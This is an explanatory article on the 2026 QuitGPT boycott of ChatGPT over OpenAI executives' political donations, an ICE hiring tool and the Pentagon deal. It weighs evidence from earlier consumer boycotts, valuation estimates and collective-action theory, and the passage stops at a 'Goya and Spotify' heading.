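# QuitGPT compared with earlier consumer boycotts of technology companies

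## What QuitGPT is and what a political boycott asks for

QuitGPT is a campaign that asks people to stop using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A loose group of activists began it in early February 2026. Their main complaint was political. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group that supports President Donald Trump. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, was also using software that runs on an OpenAI model. The campaign grew quickly at the end of February, when OpenAI agreed to supply the US military. It was still active that fall, but its organizers had turned much of their effort to the AI industry's spending on the November elections.

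A boycott is an organized refusal to buy or use a company's products in order to change its behavior or punish it. In a buycott, people do the opposite and deliberately buy from a company to reward its stance or offset a boycott. Many boycotts concern how a company makes its goods or treats its workers, while a political boycott concerns the conduct of a company or its leaders toward government, such as political donations, lobbying, advisory posts and contracts with political consequences. Whether leaders' conduct should count is disputed in QuitGPT's case, because the political donations that prompted the campaign came from an executive's household and OpenAI has denied any part in them.

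### The donations and the hiring tool

Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, had almost no history as a political donor. According to *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, an analysis of campaign finance filings by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, his largest federal contribution before September 2025 was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. In the fall of 2025, Greg and Anna Brockman gave $50 million. Half went to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, and half to Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by AI executives and investors that backs candidates who favor one national AI rulebook over state laws. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money directly to candidates.) Leading the Future had announced that the couple would give it $50 million, so $25 million was still outstanding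 when QuitGPT began.

MAGA Inc. raised more than $289 million in 2025, by NOTUS's count, which puts the Brockmans' share at a little under 9 percent. QuitGPT's organizers cited the couple's giving in their slogan that OpenAI's executives are "Trump's biggest donors." They also counted $1 million that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given to Trump's inaugural fund. The slogan is true only in a narrow sense. As QuitGPT explained further down its website, the couple gave $5 million more than any other donor in MAGA Inc.'s latest report. Over the whole of 2025, however, the cryptocurrency company Crypto.com gave more, at $30 million. Elon Musk gave more than $65 million to federal candidates and committees that year, the most of any individual in NOTUS's analysis, though that total is not limited to groups tied to Trump.

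The second grievance came from an inventory of AI uses that the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, released in late January 2026, as Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported. The department disclosed that ICE screens résumés with a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Kim (2026) in the South Korean newspaper Financial News. The tool sorts applicants for jobs at ICE and does not select immigrants for arrest, a distinction that is easy to miss in the campaign's talk of "ICE enablers." QuitGPT described the tool in one sentence on its site and did not say whether OpenAI had sold it to the agency or another supplier had built it on OpenAI's model.

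A hiring tool might have drawn little notice in another month, but ICE was at the center of national politics when the inventory came out. Federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis in January, Renee Good on the 7th and Alex Pretti on the 24th.

### Who began the campaign

The organizers have mostly stayed anonymous. On their site in early February, they called themselves "democracy activists" worried that AI companies were helping authoritarianism rise in the United States. By mid-February, QuitGPT had added that some of them had spoken publicly and others were anonymous. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* described them as a loose coalition of activists and digital organizers.

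In May 2026, Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps technology workers disclose information safely, published *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview in which the organizers describe how QuitGPT began. They had expected the Brockmans' gift to MAGA Inc. to be a huge story. When they told friends about it, the friends said they would simply switch to another chatbot. The group then made one or two Instagram posts, and by its count the first got 20 million views.

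Well-known supporters helped spread the campaign. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* reported that the actor Mark Ruffalo shared it on social media and urged followers to think about the ethics of paying for ChatGPT. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman named the singer Katy Perry as another backer in *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, an Irish Examiner column calling on Europeans to join. In the May interview, the organizers also named the former congressman Jamaal Bowman and the former New York mayor Bill de Blasio as supporters. They said that Scott Galloway, a business commentator already running a wider campaign to cancel technology subscriptions, had refocused it on ChatGPT, partly because of QuitGPT.

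Participants could keep using other chatbots. The site recommended privacy-minded or open-source services such as Confer, and it listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude as acceptable corporate choices. Besides ChatGPT, it told people to avoid only Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company.

### What the organizers demanded

The February site listed many complaints besides the donations and ICE. The organizers accused OpenAI of worsening psychosis in some users and fostering emotional dependence in others. They objected to planned advertisements and to the environmental cost of data centers, and they wrote that OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose as a nonprofit. Their demand, however, covered only political donations. They said they would stop pushing the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to end all donations to Trump, to Republicans and to "their Big Tech SuperPAC."

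Within two weeks the organizers changed the heading above that sentence from "Stop Buying Elections" to "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism," but they kept the wording of the demand the same. So the ICE tool helped recruit people, but OpenAI could have withdrawn it from the agency without meeting any condition for ending the boycott.

By May the list had changed, as the organizers' answers in *Raving Against the Machine* show.

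| Subject | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to Trump | Stop all | Stop all |
| Donations to Republicans in general | Stop all | No demand |
| Industry super PACs | Stop all donations to "their Big Tech SuperPAC" | Stop all donations to "Big Tech SuperPACs" |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | No demand | Refuse to allow AI for it |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | No demand | Refuse to allow AI for them |
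| What would end the boycott | A commitment by OpenAI's executives | Demands "met and verified" |

A few people could have granted the February demand in a single statement, and outsiders could have checked much of it because super PACs report their donors. The demand was also openly partisan. The May version no longer named Republicans, which made it easier for people with no party loyalty to support, but it added two conditions on how the military uses OpenAI's models. Meeting those conditions is up to the company, unlike an executive's private gifts, and the public can do little to verify that they are met when the models run on classified networks.

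A company has less reason to concede anything to a boycott if it expects the demands to grow. If OpenAI's executives had accepted the whole February list in March, they would have faced new conditions by May. The organizers could fairly answer that OpenAI's own conduct had changed in the meantime. But in May they described their core goal as getting OpenAI to "stop enabling authoritarianism," and nobody could say exactly when a company had met that goal.

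### How OpenAI and Brockman answered

Brockman had defended the political giving before QuitGPT existed. In a New Year's Eve post, Brockman wrote that the couple had begun "getting involved politically" because they believed the government must work closely with builders, researchers and entrepreneurs for AI to develop responsibly and for the country to stay competitive. An OpenAI spokesperson later referred NOTUS to that post. In an interview with Wired, summarized in Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*, Brockman gave the turn in public opinion against AI as another reason. Asked about the killings in Minneapolis, Brockman did not comment on them directly, replying that "AI is a uniting technology."

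In a June 1 statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It described the Brockmans' engagement with Leading the Future as "in a personal capacity, not on behalf of the company," and said it neither directed the group's activities nor had any view into its operations. According to Gizmodo, Brockman also said the couple had given to Leading the Future personally. OpenAI's statement did not mention MAGA Inc., the recipient of the gift that had started the boycott.

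There are two reasons to doubt that the person and the company can be separated so easily. First, in Bregman's account of the Wired interview, Brockman said the donations served OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, which ties a private gift to the company's purpose even if no company money moved. Second, Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports a text message that Nathan Leamer sent Transformer in May. Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, wrote that four entities were funding the project and that "OpenAI is just one of them." The message suggests that OpenAI gave money, but it is weak evidence of whose account the money came from. Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for its president, as QuitGPT's organizers do when they write that OpenAI is the top spender behind the super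 PAC.

Bregman's headline, that a subscription is "bankrolling authoritarianism," implies that monthly fees flow through OpenAI to Trump. That link is weak, because by QuitGPT's own figures OpenAI loses three times what it earns, and the Brockmans gave from their own fortune. But a boycott can work without the link if Brockman or his colleagues care enough about losing users to change what an executive does with private money.

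### From the Pentagon deal to the fall

According to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, Anthropic refused at the end of February to give the Department of Defense unrestricted use of its AI systems, and hours after the talks broke down OpenAI announced its own agreement to put its models on the military's classified networks. The Pentagon then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defense work. Local News Matters (2026) reported that OpenAI maintained its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the company added further safeguards within days.

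QuitGPT's organizers accused Altman of accepting a "corrupt deal" and called a protest at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco for March 3. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, reported from the scene, put the crowd at about three dozen, and Open's *‘QuitGPT’* put it at 40 to 50. Protesters chanted against robot wars and chalked "Quit your job!" on the street for OpenAI's employees. Most of those who spoke to Platformer used AI regularly and many had recently left ChatGPT, but several had nothing to quit because they already preferred Claude. Their worries ranged from data centers' water use to billionaires' power and human extinction. Platformer's reporter doubted that they formed a coalition and judged QuitGPT less a coherent boycott than an early test of whether unease about AI could become organized politics. That is a reasonable reading of the rally, but the rally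 is weaker evidence about the boycott itself, because people can quit ChatGPT at home on their phones in a few seconds.

Over the following months, the campaign spread to schools and universities. In May the organizers named groups at Harvard, Stanford, Columbia, Middlebury, Northeastern and the University of Edinburgh. They said one person at Edinburgh had gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth more than a million dollars a year. That petition targeted an institution's contract rather than a single user's subscription. High school students from a conservative town in Minnesota were setting up QuitGPT clubs, and a group at the University of California, Berkeley, was planning a QuitGPT rave. By then the organizers claimed over four million participants, a total that includes people who only shared a post.

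In June, after reports that OpenAI had confidentially filed for an initial public offering, QuitGPT issued a statement comparing the company to a "greedy optimization" algorithm, which takes the best immediate gain at every step and ignores later consequences. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* noted that the group's complaint had by then widened to OpenAI's power in general, including its influence over politics and government contracts.

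The next large action targeted OpenAI's political influence and had little to do with subscriptions. On August 10 more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office. Police ended the protest after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) named the climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT as the organizers. Some of the signs read "OpenAI bought my Senator," and the occupation was part of a series of protests that called on politicians to "Dump Big Tech." By September QuitGPT's organizers had also brought together more than 50 groups in support of a pledge for politicians to refuse Leading the Future's money, and they promoted the pledge on QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* site. On October 1 *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial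 AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Brockman would not pay the remaining $25 million.

Some protests at OpenAI's offices were part of other campaigns. In March, nearly 200 people marched past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to demand a pause in AI development. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) listed QuitGPT members among the participants, but the march was part of a campaign called Stop the AI Race. Activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters again on October 20, as KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported. That rally was part of a national walkout, and the 18 partner organizations listed on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page include Sunrise Movement but not QuitGPT. The walkout's organizers wanted to freeze AI development, whereas QuitGPT's organizers had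 said in May that they were "not an anti-AI movement."

### Exit, voice and three questions

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, supplied the usual terms for what dissatisfied customers can do. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to whoever is in charge, which he called voice. Exit takes little effort, but managers see only a fall in sales and have to guess the reason. Voice gives them the reason, but they can ignore complaints if nobody seems likely to leave. Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between the two, because boycotters leave but say why and offer to return once the company changes its policy.

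QuitGPT combines exit and voice by asking supporters to cancel their subscriptions and publishing a list of demands. Its offer that they will return if the demands are met is doubtful. Hirschman observed that people often boycott a supplier they cannot replace, doing without the product for a while, and such people have good reason to come back. QuitGPT sends its supporters to other chatbots, which makes joining easy. But a person who has settled into Claude may never return, whatever Brockman does with the money, and in that case OpenAI recovers nothing by giving in. Some of those who moved to Claude in March were also rewarding Anthropic for its refusal, so their switch was both a boycott of OpenAI and a buycott of Anthropic. The protests and the pledge of August and September were almost pure voice, since people could ask a senator to turn down a donation without having a ChatGPT account.

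Whether a political boycott worked depends on three questions, which apply equally to QuitGPT, the 2017 DeleteUber campaign against the ride-hailing company Uber, and the later campaigns against Musk's companies Tesla and X. The first is whether people left. People can sign a petition or share a post without leaving, and someone who deletes an app in anger can reinstall it a week later.

The test of a political boycott is whether the company makes a concession, meaning a change in its political conduct that meets all or part of the campaign's stated demand. Apologies and clarifications do not count. OpenAI's June statement, for example, was not a concession because it described what the company already did and left its executives as free to donate as before.

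The hardest of the three questions is whether the departures caused the change, because answering it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the boycott. A company that is losing customers over politics usually faces anger from its own employees as well, and often from politicians and the press, and any of these might have led it to change anyway. It is also possible to miss an effect that a boycott did have. QuitGPT's organizers wanted to make an example of OpenAI so that other chief executives would "think twice" about supporting Trump, but if an executive decided not to donate for that reason, campaign finance filings would not show it.

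## The case that a narrow and easy boycott can move a company

QuitGPT's supporters believe a boycott can win if it asks many people to do one small thing to one vulnerable company. Rutger Bregman, the historian who urged Europeans to join, made this argument in *Quit ChatGPT*, a March 2026 column that ran in the Guardian and the Irish Examiner. He wrote that the most effective consumer boycotts in history were narrow and easy. A narrow boycott has a single target, so thousands of small decisions all hurt the same company. An easy one leaves people with good alternatives, so even those who care only a little will take part.

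Bregman used the same rule to explain why other boycotts failed. People who quit Facebook lost their contacts, family photos and community groups, and many Americans could hardly imagine life without Amazon, so boycotting those companies was too hard. Canceling ChatGPT, he said, takes ten seconds, and other chatbots are as good or better. In an interview for VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), he recommended Anthropic, the maker of Claude, saying the company had proved it had principles.

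### How well the historical examples fit

The three successes Bregman named fit the rule unevenly. In Montgomery, Alabama, Black residents stayed off the segregated city buses for 381 days, beginning in December 1955. They had one target, but taking part was hard, since people had to walk to work or rely on a carpool of about 300 private cars. Galloway (2026), in *The Algebra of Resistance*, put the bus system's loss at about $3,000 a day, which comes to more than $1.1 million over the whole boycott. Bregman credits the boycott with breaking segregated transit across the South. But the city held out for more than a year, and segregation on its buses ended only after the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional.

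The Nestlé boycott began in 1977 over the company's marketing of infant formula in poor countries. Shoppers could easily buy another brand of coffee, yet Nestlé did not agree to follow the World Health Organization's code on selling formula until 1984. The code, adopted in 1981, had put the company under pressure from governments as well as shoppers.

Bud Light is the best example of how easily customers can leave. In 2023 conservatives stopped buying the beer after its maker worked with a transgender influencer on a promotion. US sales fell by roughly a quarter and stayed down, since drinkers only had to switch to another brand. However, the boycotters never agreed on a demand, so the case shows that an easy boycott can punish a company but is weaker evidence that it can win a concession.

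Bregman had made a shorter version of the argument on LinkedIn in February, using only Montgomery as an example. NickLaing (2026) shared it in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence. He asked whether even a 5 percent chance of harming or reforming OpenAI might justify support. Commenter Michael Dickens objected that Bregman had offered one case and no evidence that the boycott was an important cause of desegregation. NickLaing agreed to call the case "decent" instead of "strong," but replied that activists have often won by picking one thing. He gave the example of a three-year campaign in a Ugandan district against cheap spirits in plastic sachets. The campaign won a local ban by building a coalition of churches, mosques, charities and local government, so it supports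 having a narrow aim but isn't evidence about boycotts.

Bregman added Nestlé and Bud Light in March, but this did not answer Dickens, because Bregman picked his successful boycotts knowing how they had ended. The failed boycotts he named were all hard to join. His cases therefore cannot show how often a narrow and easy boycott fails, which someone deciding whether to start one would need to know.

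### Why OpenAI looked like a good target

QuitGPT's organizers also argued that OpenAI was unusually easy to hurt. ChatGPT is the biggest chatbot, they wrote, but its advantage is "fragile." Its users tend to be young and progressive, and many have never heard of the alternatives, so telling them about the others might be enough. Bregman added that OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026, that its market share had dropped from 69 to 45 percent in a year, and that it had started running advertisements. He believed investors were watching subscriber numbers so closely that they would notice every cancellation.

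The drop in market share is good evidence that people will switch chatbots, but most of it came before the boycott, so politics cannot have been the main reason. OpenAI's losses are harder to interpret, because a company that needs new investment has to keep showing growth, which gives its subscribers some power over it, but investors can also keep it going while customers leave. According to 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, OpenAI completed a record $122 billion funding round in March, the month after QuitGPT began. The round would cover a $14 billion loss more than eight times over.

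The organizers also hoped to deter other executives, so the boycott could be worthwhile even if OpenAI never conceded anything. But those executives would need to see that the boycott had hurt OpenAI, and outsiders cannot easily see what a private company has lost. This is one reason the campaigners put so much effort into estimating the dollar value of cancellations.

### Resist and Unsubscribe

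Before he joined forces with QuitGPT, Scott Galloway, a business commentator who teaches marketing at New York University, had already started a boycott of a much longer list of companies. On January 30, 2026, days after federal agents killed Alex Pretti, he announced Resist and Unsubscribe, which asked Americans to cancel technology subscriptions for the month of February. The goal was to use pressure on the companies to make Trump pull immigration agents out of American cities.

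Galloway argued in *Resist and Unsubscribe* (2026) that Trump responds to markets rather than protests. Trump paused most of his new tariffs in April 2025 after turmoil in the bond market, and in January 2026 he backed away from punishing European countries over Greenland after stocks fell. Seven technology companies make up more than a third of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and their share prices reflect expectations of fast growth. If enough people canceled their subscriptions, he reasoned, growth would slow, share prices would fall, and the chief executives Trump listens to would have a reason to push back. Galloway wrote that a 2 percent fall in revenue would make no difference at the cosmetics company L'Oréal but would matter at OpenAI.

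Galloway cited two recent examples of the link between growth and share prices. T-Mobile added 30,000 fewer phone subscribers than analysts expected and lost $12 billion in market value in after-hours trading. Microsoft lost more than $350 billion in a day after growth at Azure, its cloud division, slowed by one percentage point. These cases show that a small shortfall in growth can greatly reduce a company's market value. But T-Mobile lost $400,000 in value per missing subscriber, far more than anyone spends on a phone plan, because investors were reacting to what the shortfall suggested about the company's future. If they knew that a month-long protest had caused a similar shortfall, they might expect the customers to come back and sell far fewer shares. Azure is also a poor comparison because it mostly serves businesses, which a consumer boycott does not reach.

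The campaign named ten consumer technology companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Paramount+, Meta, Uber, Netflix, OpenAI and X (Stoller, 2026, *Your spend as a ‘weapon’*). It named eight more, including AT&T, Dell, FedEx and Home Depot, because Galloway considered them enablers of ICE.

By February 20, Galloway had counted more than 1.5 million visits to the Resist and Unsubscribe website and estimated that the campaign had cost the technology companies a quarter of a billion dollars in market value. The estimate was based on assumptions rather than an observed loss. According to its website, the campaign assumed that 5 percent of page views led to cancellations and that each of those visitors dropped two subscriptions at $15 a month each. It then multiplied a year of that lost revenue by ten, which it used as a standard ratio of a company's value to its revenue. For 1.5 million visits,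 this method gives 75,000 people cancelling, $27 million in lost annual revenue and $270 million in lost market value, which is close to Galloway's figure.

Only the traffic figure in that estimate was measured. Galloway defended the 5 percent rate by noting that many online shops turn 2 to 4 percent of visitors into buyers and that his visitors were more motivated. At a rate of 1 percent, the estimate would fall to $54 million. Galloway told Stoller that the campaign was a "modest-to-tangible success" and that, from what he had heard, employees were discussing it in product meetings and cafeterias but boards were not.

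Lucy Atkinson, who studies advertising at the University of Texas at Austin, thought the campaign asked for too much. Big Tech is part of so many daily activities that opting out "could be really hard to do," she said in NPR's *DVDs and public transit*. She thought boycotts work best when people have workable alternatives, and that they have to last. Jake Ward, a participant in Colorado who had canceled five services, feared that many people would resubscribe in March, after the one-month boycott. Galloway said critics of the short duration might be right. Atkinson did think a month away might weaken people's dependence on the services, which could lead to a longer boycott.

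One answer to Atkinson was that nobody had to quit everything. In The Bulwark's "You *Can* Do Something To Hurt the Oligarchs," a columnist warned against the "Abstinence Fallacy," the belief that a rule is not worth keeping unless you can keep it completely. The columnist had kept Netflix, YouTube Premium and Apple's cloud storage but canceled ChatGPT, Apple TV and Audible. Letting people choose which services to cancel makes a boycott easier to join, but it also spreads the cancellations over many companies, and each may lose too few customers to notice.

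Galloway eventually responded by narrowing the campaign. The Resist and Unsubscribe site began recommending QuitGPT to "a one-action kind of person," and in mid-March he announced in Prof G Media's *The Resistance Comes for OpenAI* that the campaign would now focus on OpenAI. He borrowed Bregman's reasoning about single, vulnerable targets. The list of acceptable products also changed. In January he had asked people to drop Claude along with ChatGPT, but by March he was praising Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for standing up to the Pentagon.

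The change was largely a concession to Atkinson's point about difficulty. It also weakened the original plan, which depended on frightening stock market investors. Trump can watch Apple's and Amazon's share prices fall, but OpenAI was not publicly traded. Galloway had suggested in January that a cutback in AI spending could spill over to Nvidia and Microsoft, but a boycott that sends people from ChatGPT to Claude moves spending within the industry without necessarily reducing it.

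### The $1.5 billion estimate

In *Raving Against the Machine*, the May interview, QuitGPT's organizers estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations and a $1.5 billion fall in OpenAI's market value. Psst.org said it had not verified either number. The organizers did not show their calculation, but Galloway's method gives nearly the same fall in value. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, so 200,000 cancellations would reduce OpenAI's annual revenue by $48 million. In March Galloway put OpenAI's valuation at $840 billion, or 34 times its revenue, and 34 times $48 million is about $1.6 billion.

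The answer depends heavily on the ratio, and the campaigners used several.

| Ratio of value to revenue | Source of the ratio | Value of one cancellation | Value of 200,000 cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Resist and Unsubscribe, for all its targets | $2,400 | $480 million |
| 34 | Prof G Media, March 2026 | $8,160 | $1.63 billion |
| 42.5 | Galloway, February 2026 | $10,200 | $2.04 billion |

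Galloway's well-known claim that each cancellation costs OpenAI $10,000 in value is based on the highest ratio of valuation to revenue, $850 billion to $20 billion. In March he repeated the $10,000 figure alongside the ratio of 34, which supports only about $8,200.

Even with the right ratio, the loss is inferred rather than observed. A listed company's value changes every trading day, so analysts can look for a drop after bad news. A private company has a price only when someone buys its shares, usually in a funding round or a sale of employees' stock. Mawson (2026) reported in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* that OpenAI filed for a stock market listing in June without setting a date.

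The available valuations of OpenAI show no fall. The company bought back employees' shares in August at a valuation of $852 billion, the same as in the March funding round, according to 金融界. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round* that by October the company was discussing a new round that could value it at $1.4 trillion. The valuation might still have been higher without the boycott, but a $1.5 billion effect can't be detected in valuations this large and infrequent.

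Multiplying lost revenue by 34 can also overstate the loss in value, because that ratio reflects what investors will pay for the whole company, including products it has not built and business customers it has not signed. Losing one $20-a-month subscriber removes $240 a year in revenue. It lowers the company's value by 34 times that amount only if investors take the loss as a sign of slower growth everywhere. If they see a one-time protest, the loss in value could be much closer to the lost revenue.

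That revenue was small for OpenAI. Galloway had set a 2 percent drop as the point where the company would notice. On revenue of $20 billion, that is $400 million a year, or nearly 1.7 million subscribers paying $20 a month. The organizers claimed less than an eighth as many cancellations. OpenAI was also growing, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported that revenue had leveled off that fall, with quarterly performance nearly 20 percent below the company's own projections. The boycott probably explains little of that shortfall, since $48 million is about a tenth of 1 percent of $50 billion.

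Only about 5 percent of ChatGPT's users paid for it in 2025. A free user who leaves takes away no subscription revenue and saves OpenAI the cost of answering their questions. Bregman urged free users to leave anyway because their conversations "feed the machine." On the Effective Altruism Forum, Dickens leaned toward the same advice, reasoning that high usage numbers help OpenAI raise money. This is plausible for a company that depends on investment, but the organizers' formula assigns no value to a free user's departure.

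### Three companies that reversed quickly

Companies that gave in within days support the argument better. The clearest case is GoDaddy, which registers internet domain names. In 2011 it supported the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), a US copyright bill that would have let courts order internet companies to cut off foreign websites accused of piracy. On December 22 a Reddit user announced plans to move 51 domains to another registrar and proposed that everyone else do the same on December 29. GoDaddy first answered that it had seen no effect on its business. A day later it dropped its support for the bill. Its chief executive, Warren Adelman, said GoDaddy would back SOPA "when and if the Internet community supports it." On December 29 the company announced that it opposed the bill and acknowledged that its earlier support had caused an unusual number of customers to transfer their domains.

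The boycott of GoDaddy was narrow and fairly easy to join, since many registrars sold the same service. According to press counts at the time, customers transferred more than 20,000 domains away on December 23 alone. That was a small share of the tens of millions GoDaddy managed, and it was gaining new domains as well. The threat of a larger exodus probably mattered more than the domains already lost, because GoDaddy gave way six days before the planned transfer day. Ordinary customers also had powerful allies. Wikipedia's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, said its domains would leave, and the head of the Cheezburger humor sites threatened to move about 1,000. Google, Facebook and other large internet companies had already opposed the bill, so GoDaddy was at odds with much of its own industry. Still, given the speed of the reversal and the company's own statement, customers very likely played some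 part.

Galloway's preferred recent example was Disney. On September 17, 2025, its ABC network suspended Jimmy Kimmel's late-night show over remarks about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, had threatened action, and two large owners of local stations had said they would not air the show. Viewers began canceling Disney+ and Hulu, Disney's streaming services. On September 22 Disney announced that Kimmel would return the next day.

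Antenna, a firm that estimates streaming subscriptions, found that the share of Disney+ subscribers who canceled doubled from 4 percent in August to 8 percent in September, while Hulu's rose from 5 to 10 percent. That is a far larger exodus than any Galloway could document in February. But the figures cover a whole month, and Disney announced a price increase on September 23, which may have driven some people away. Hollywood unions also condemned the suspension, more than 400 entertainers signed a letter defending Kimmel, and some Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, criticized the FCC chairman. Disney needs writers and actors as much as subscribers, and it said it decided to bring Kimmel back after talking with him. The cancellations were probably one of several reasons, but public evidence doesn't show how much they mattered.

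Customers' role is least clear in the case of Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. In October 2025 Ring announced a partnership with Flock Safety, whose license plate cameras many police departments use. Under the plan, police using Flock's software could ask Ring owners for footage. Privacy advocates objected, partly because of reports that local police had searched Flock's data on behalf of immigration agents. Anger grew in February 2026, when Ring ran a Super Bowl ad showing neighborhood cameras working together to find a lost dog, which many viewers saw as mass surveillance. Four days after the game, Ring and Flock called off the partnership.

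Ring said the project would have needed more time and resources than expected. Some owners posted videos of themselves removing their cameras, but Ring published no figures on cancellations or returns. Senator Ed Markey was also pressing Amazon over Ring's use of facial recognition that week. The timing suggests that the backlash mattered, and a company has an obvious reason not to say so, but there is no way to separate the effect of lost customers from that of bad publicity.

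GoDaddy and Ring also had little to give up. Congress had not passed SOPA, and the link between Ring and Flock had never gone into service. Disney only had to bring back a show it had suspended for less than a week. QuitGPT made a similar kind of demand, but the Brockmans had already given their own money to MAGA Inc., so the campaign could at most win a promise from them about future donations.

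## The case that boycotts are too small and too short

Skeptics think a company that faces a harder demand than GoDaddy, Disney or Ring did can usually wait out a boycott. In their view, too few customers leave a large company to hurt it, and most who do leave return before the loss matters.

### What 10 million departures would cost OpenAI

In the week after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, Alberto Romero (2026) argued in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that the boycott was too small. He assumed that 10 million people would leave ChatGPT, a deliberately high number. About 5 percent of users pay, so OpenAI would lose 500,000 subscribers at $20 a month each, which comes to $10 million a month or $120 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue he gave as the company's target for 2026 (he put it at 0.33 percent, which is slightly too low). By November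 OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, and the same loss would be less than a quarter of 1 percent of that.

The 5 percent paying rate is the least reliable number in the calculation, because people who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions are probably more likely to have one than the average user. MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported in March that the campaign's website claimed 1.5 million canceled subscriptions, more than seven times the number the organizers said in May that they had directly caused. Even if 1.5 million were right, OpenAI would lose $360 million a year, or 1.2 percent of $30 billion. At Romero's paying rate, 50 million people would have to leave to reach Galloway's threshold of 2 percent.

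Romero also used a laboratory finding to estimate how many people would have to leave before ChatGPT was in real danger. The finding was that a committed minority can overturn a group's habits once it makes up 25 percent of the group. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is 225 million people, 90 times the 2.5 million supporters QuitGPT claimed at the time.

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 194 people, recruited online and divided into ten groups. In each round, group members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name, and the researchers then added confederates who kept using a different one. Where the confederates made up less than 25 percent of the group,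 on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. Where they made up 25 percent or more, between 72 and 100 percent of the other members were using it.

This result does not transfer to a market. In the naming game, a player's best choice depends on what everyone else chooses, so once the new name comes up often enough, players do better by switching to it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to edit a letter gains little when the neighbors use it too and loses little when they stop, so there is no reason to expect a sudden collapse at 25 percent or any other share. The confederates also never wavered, whereas real boycotters often do. And a boycott does not have to convert most customers, since a company might change its conduct after losing 3 percent of its revenue. Centola and colleagues wrote that 25 percent is not a universal value, and Romero conceded that the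 threshold for abandoning a product might be lower. The revenue calculation is a better argument, and it does not depend on the comparison with the naming game.

### Why one person has little reason to join

Boycotts face a collective action problem. Even people who want a boycott to succeed may not join it, because each person who joins has to give something up but hardly affects the result.

Suppose a subscriber slightly prefers ChatGPT to Claude but also wants Brockman to stop funding MAGA Inc. Canceling means giving up the preferred product, and it will almost certainly not change Brockman's decision, because $240 a year is about one part in 125 million of $30 billion. John and Klein (2003), in *The Boycott Puzzle*, call this the small-agent problem. They distinguish it from free-riding, which is the temptation to keep ChatGPT and let other people cancel in the hope that Brockman stops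 giving. Every customer can reason this way, so many people can sympathize with a boycott while few join it.

*Why We Boycott* (Klein, Smith and John, 2004) examined a boycott of a multinational company that had closed factories. People who thought the closures egregious were more likely to join, but only a minority did. MediaPost's columnist, who canceled ChatGPT in March, expected little effect on a company with $13.1 billion in revenue the year before. The columnist compared canceling to writing a cranky letter to a chief executive who would almost certainly not listen. The columnist did it anyway because it felt good, the kind of motive that helps explain why boycotts happen at all.

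The problem is milder for QuitGPT than for most boycotts because joining requires so little sacrifice. But users who would lose little by leaving may also feel no urgency to leave.

*Exit versus Voice*, an economics paper by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), gives another reason to expect small effects. It models a market in which some customers and investors care about the harm companies do. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's summary, *Exit vs. Voice*, if 10 percent of people boycott, fewer than 10 percent of companies clean up. When the boycotters leave, prices fall, which attracts buyers who do not care about the harm. This mechanism is weaker for a subscription whose price stays at $20 a month, though OpenAI could get a similar result by offering discounts to people about to cancel.

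### Goya and Spotify

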